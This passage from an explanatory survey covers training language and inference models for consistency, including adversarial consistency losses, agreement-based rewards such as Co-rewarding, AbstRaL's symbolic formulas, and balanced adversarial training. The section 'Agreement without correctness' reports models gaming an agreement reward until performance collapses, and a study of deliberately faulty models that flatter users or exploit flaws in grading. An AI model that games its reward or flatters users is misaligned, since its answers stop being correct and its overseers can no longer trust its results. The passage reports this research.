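To find useful training examples, Minervini and Riedel search for sentences that make this loss as large as possible. A separate language model checks their perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is, and the search discards sentences above a limit τ:

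maximise J_I(S) subject to perplexity(S) ≤ τ

The search starts from sentences in the training data or from the language model. It changes a word, removes a phrase, or inserts a phrase from another sentence, and keeps the version with the highest loss. One edit produced the pair "A dog swims in the water" and "A dog is swimming outside", raising the loss from 0.00 to 0.99. DAM assigned a probability close to 1 that the second sentence contradicted the first, but didn't predict a contradiction when the sentences were swapped. The filter also let through the incomplete sentence "A person that is holding".

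Training then minimises

J_D(D, Θ) + λ max_S J_I(S; Θ)

where Θ stands for the network's weights and D for the labelled data. J_D is the ordinary loss, which is high when the network gives the correct labels low probabilities, and λ sets how much the rules count. For each batch of labelled pairs, the method searches for new violations against the current network, computes both losses and adjusts the weights. LAVA's retraining, by contrast, used edits chosen against the old networks.

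Training needs the ordinary loss because a network that always answered "entailment" would satisfy all five rules but label only about a third of SNLI correctly.

### What the training achieved

Minervini and Riedel trained the three networks for ten more passes through the data. They report a drastic fall in violations, which they plot for different values of λ without stating the numbers. Accuracy on the standard SNLI test hardly changed. On MultiNLI, a more varied set, accuracy rose by 0.2 points for DAM, 0.6 for ESIM and 2.7 for cBiLSTM.

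They also built a harder test set for each original network from the 100 SNLI test pairs with the greatest inconsistency loss under the first four rules. They added a reversed copy of each pair and labelled the reversed pairs by hand. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after the new training.

| Network | Standard SNLI test | Pairs chosen against DAM | Pairs chosen against ESIM | Pairs chosen against cBiLSTM |
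|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 86.3 → 86.4 | 47.4 → 83.3 | 55.7 → 71.4 | 81.5 → 93.0 |
| ESIM | 87.3 → 87.6 | 72.4 → 89.1 | 52.1 → 78.1 | 87.0 → 96.5 |
| cBiLSTM | 81.0 → 81.1 | 56.3 → 85.4 | 47.9 → 74.0 | 51.5 → 92.5 |

Failures often transferred between networks. The original cBiLSTM did even worse on ESIM's pairs than on its own. But DAM and ESIM answered most of cBiLSTM's pairs correctly, so a weak network's failures are a poor guide to those of stronger ones.

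Each network gained most on the pairs chosen against it: 41 points for cBiLSTM, 36 for DAM and 26 for ESIM. Minervini and Riedel chose pairs on which the original network contradicted itself, so these gains are partly due to the selection. Almost any different network would do better on those pairs, as ESIM did on DAM's pairs even without training on the rules. The gains on pairs chosen against other networks are stronger evidence, but all the pairs test the same rules that the networks trained on.

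### Rewarding agreement in language models

*It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar objective for language models. Its score φ is 0 if a group of answers satisfies "input relation implies output relation" and −1 otherwise. This turns the definition of a metamorphic relation into a training signal. One version maximises L + λE[φ], where L measures performance on individual inputs and E[φ] is the average score.

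The simplest way to teach a relation is to train on transformed inputs. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on paraphrased questions made small models about as consistent as larger ones. Other methods use reinforcement learning to reward matching answers, and one of the strongest needs no labels.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, give a model a mathematics problem and a reworded version, and sample several answers to each. The most common answer to the reworded problem serves as the label for the original, and vice versa. An answer earns 1 if it matches this label and 0 if it doesn't. Training then compares each reward r with the others in its group:

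advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If three of four answers match, each of the three has an advantage of about 0.58 and the fourth has −1.73, so training makes the matching answer more likely. Training also reinforces a mistake if it is the most common answer to both versions.

The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of Qwen3-8B-Base after training on problems from the MATH benchmark.

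| Reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| Most common answer to the same problem | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Most common answer to the other version | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |

On three tests, training with agreement between versions of a problem worked nearly as well as training with correct labels, and on GSM8K it worked better. These results are accuracies on ordinary problems, so they don't show how often the model still contradicts itself when a problem is reworded.

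The benefit also depends on what the model already knows. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen models with extensive mathematical training could improve with rewards based on their own outputs. Llama models could not, although a small one could after it was first trained on written-out reasoning.

### Agreement without correctness

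A model that always answered "0", as VisualBERT and ViLBERT mostly did when counting objects, would satisfy every relation that requires equal answers. It would also earn the full reward in Co-rewarding, because "0" would be the most common answer to both versions of each question. All the rewards in a group would then be equal, so they would not train the model to answer differently.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded agreement among a model's answers to the same problem. At first the model improved about as much as it did with correct labels, but it could later learn to maximise agreement at the expense of correctness, until its performance collapsed. Stopping early and choosing the order of the problems helped only partly. Rewarding agreement between answers to two wordings of a problem makes such a collapse harder to reach but doesn't rule it out.

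Rewarding agreement is safer when the reward also depends on correctness. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shuffles the options of a multiple-choice question and rewards agreement together with a correct answer. This raised average accuracy over ordinary reinforcement learning by 2.2 points on video questions and 1.5 points on mathematics questions with pictures.

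Consistency training can also entrench a fault. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven training methods on 108 models that had been deliberately given faults. Some of the models were sycophantic and confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. Every method made this sycophancy worse more often than better, reducing it in 12% to 42% of runs. Results were better for models that had learned to exploit flaws in how their work was graded, and two of the methods helped these models in 80% of runs.

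### Solving the problem in symbols

*AbstRaL* (Gao, Bosselut and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to replace the numbers in a problem with symbols and work out a formula, instead of rewarding agreement. A conventional program then evaluates the formula. In the problem about Sophia's shrimps, a would stand for the 6 peeled a minute, b and c for the 30 sautéed in 10 minutes, and d for the total of 90. The model would write d/a + (d/b) × c, and the program would return 45. The formula stays the same when the numbers change. If the five small shrimps also receive a symbol, the model has to leave that symbol out of the formula.

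Gao and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite solutions from GSM8K in this form, and kept those that still produced the correct answer. After fine-tuning on them, the model received two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for resembling the reference formula:

r = r_max × (1 − edit distance / length of the longer formula)

The edit distance is the number of symbols to insert, delete or replace. If this distance is 2 and the longer formula has 10 symbols, the model gets 80% of the maximum.

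The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM-Plus, which contains altered versions of 1,319 GSM8K problems.

| Model | Method | Original | New numbers | Reworded | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Examples in the prompt | 42.4 | 34.8 | 43.6 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reinforcement learning on ordinary solutions | 38.0 | 30.9 | 40.8 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AbstRaL | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.3 | 36.5 |
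| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Examples in the prompt | 91.8 | 84.1 | 90.5 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning on ordinary solutions | 93.4 | 86.0 | 90.4 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AbstRaL | 89.2 | 89.1 | 89.9 | 82.3 |

With AbstRaL, new numbers no longer lowered either model's accuracy. The small model also improved greatly on problems with distractors, but the larger model scored only 0.8 points higher on them than with ordinary reinforcement learning. AbstRaL also lowered the larger model's accuracy on the original problems, so its smaller drop when distractors were added comes mostly from a lower starting point.

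The outside tools explain little of the gain, since accuracy fell by at most one percentage point when the models did every step themselves. AbstRaL's solutions also begin with a list of sub-questions and quote the relevant quantities at each step. Without this layout, the larger model's accuracy on problems with distractors fell from 82.3% to 66.8%, but its accuracy with new numbers fell by less than one percentage point.

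### Do the gains carry over to new relations?

AbstRaL gives some evidence that they do. Its training data came from ordinary GSM8K problems without added distractors, yet both models handled distractors better than with prompting alone. The larger model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, also rose from 43.7% to 54.8%, although most gains on other general tests were below one point. Those tests measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the model became more consistent.

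*NormWorlds-CF* (Zhang, 2026) tested transfer more directly. In one of its small worlds, apprentices may not enter an archive, but anyone on an emergency rescue may. The second rule takes priority, so an apprentice on a rescue may enter. Deleting the emergency reverses the answer, deleting the priority leaves the conflict unresolved, and adding an irrelevant fact changes nothing. The model has to identify which of four kinds of edit distinguishes two worlds and describe the edit's effects, and a solver checks the result.

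Training Qwen3-1.7B with a reward built from these relations, rather than a reward for exact answers, raised its accuracy at identifying the edit from 24.2% to 33.8% on new worlds of familiar types. On worlds with unfamiliar structures, accuracy was 25.8% with either reward, about the same as guessing among four options. The relation-based reward still reduced how often the model confused edits that matter with edits that don't on those worlds, from 66.7% to 57.1%.

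### When a model becomes too stable

Training a model to ignore harmless changes can also make it ignore important ones, the undersensitivity that Welbl and colleagues found in reading comprehension. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) measured this side effect in *Balanced Adversarial Training*. They trained models with SAFER, which randomly replaces words with synonyms during training, and then attacked them on MultiNLI with a synonym attack, which succeeds if the model changes its answer, and an antonym attack, which succeeds if the model keeps it.

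| Model | Training | Standard accuracy (%) | Synonym attack success (%) | Antonym attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| BERT | SAFER | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| BERT | Balanced | 84.7 | 25.7 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 87.7 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| RoBERTa | SAFER | 86.2 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| RoBERTa | Balanced | 87.4 | 27.5 | 33.0 |

SAFER cut the success rate of synonym attacks by more than two-thirds but made antonym attacks more successful. Standard accuracy barely changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed this trade-off. Bao and colleagues found a larger trade-off in Qwen2. Training the model to give the same answers to equivalent rules made it much worse at detecting deleted information.

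The balanced method of Chen, Ji and Evans uses both kinds of change. It trains the model to represent a sentence and its synonym version similarly, and a sentence and its antonym version differently. One form adds this term to the ordinary loss:

α d(x, x_s) + β max(0, m − d(x, x_a))

Here d is the distance between two representations, x_s is the synonym version of x, and x_a is the antonym version. The weights α and β set the balance, and the second term has no further effect once the distance reaches m. The balanced results in the table come from a related form that compares all three versions at once. This form resists both attacks better than ordinary training does, though SAFER resists synonym attacks better.

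The antonym results need some caution, because an antonym doesn't always change the correct answer. Chen, Ji and Evans give the example "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun". Replacing "great" with "bad" leaves a sentence that supports the same conclusion about outdoor activities. A model that wrongly changed its answer here would count as having resisted the attack. A solver that recomputes the answer after each edit, as in *NormWorlds-CF*, avoids this problem.
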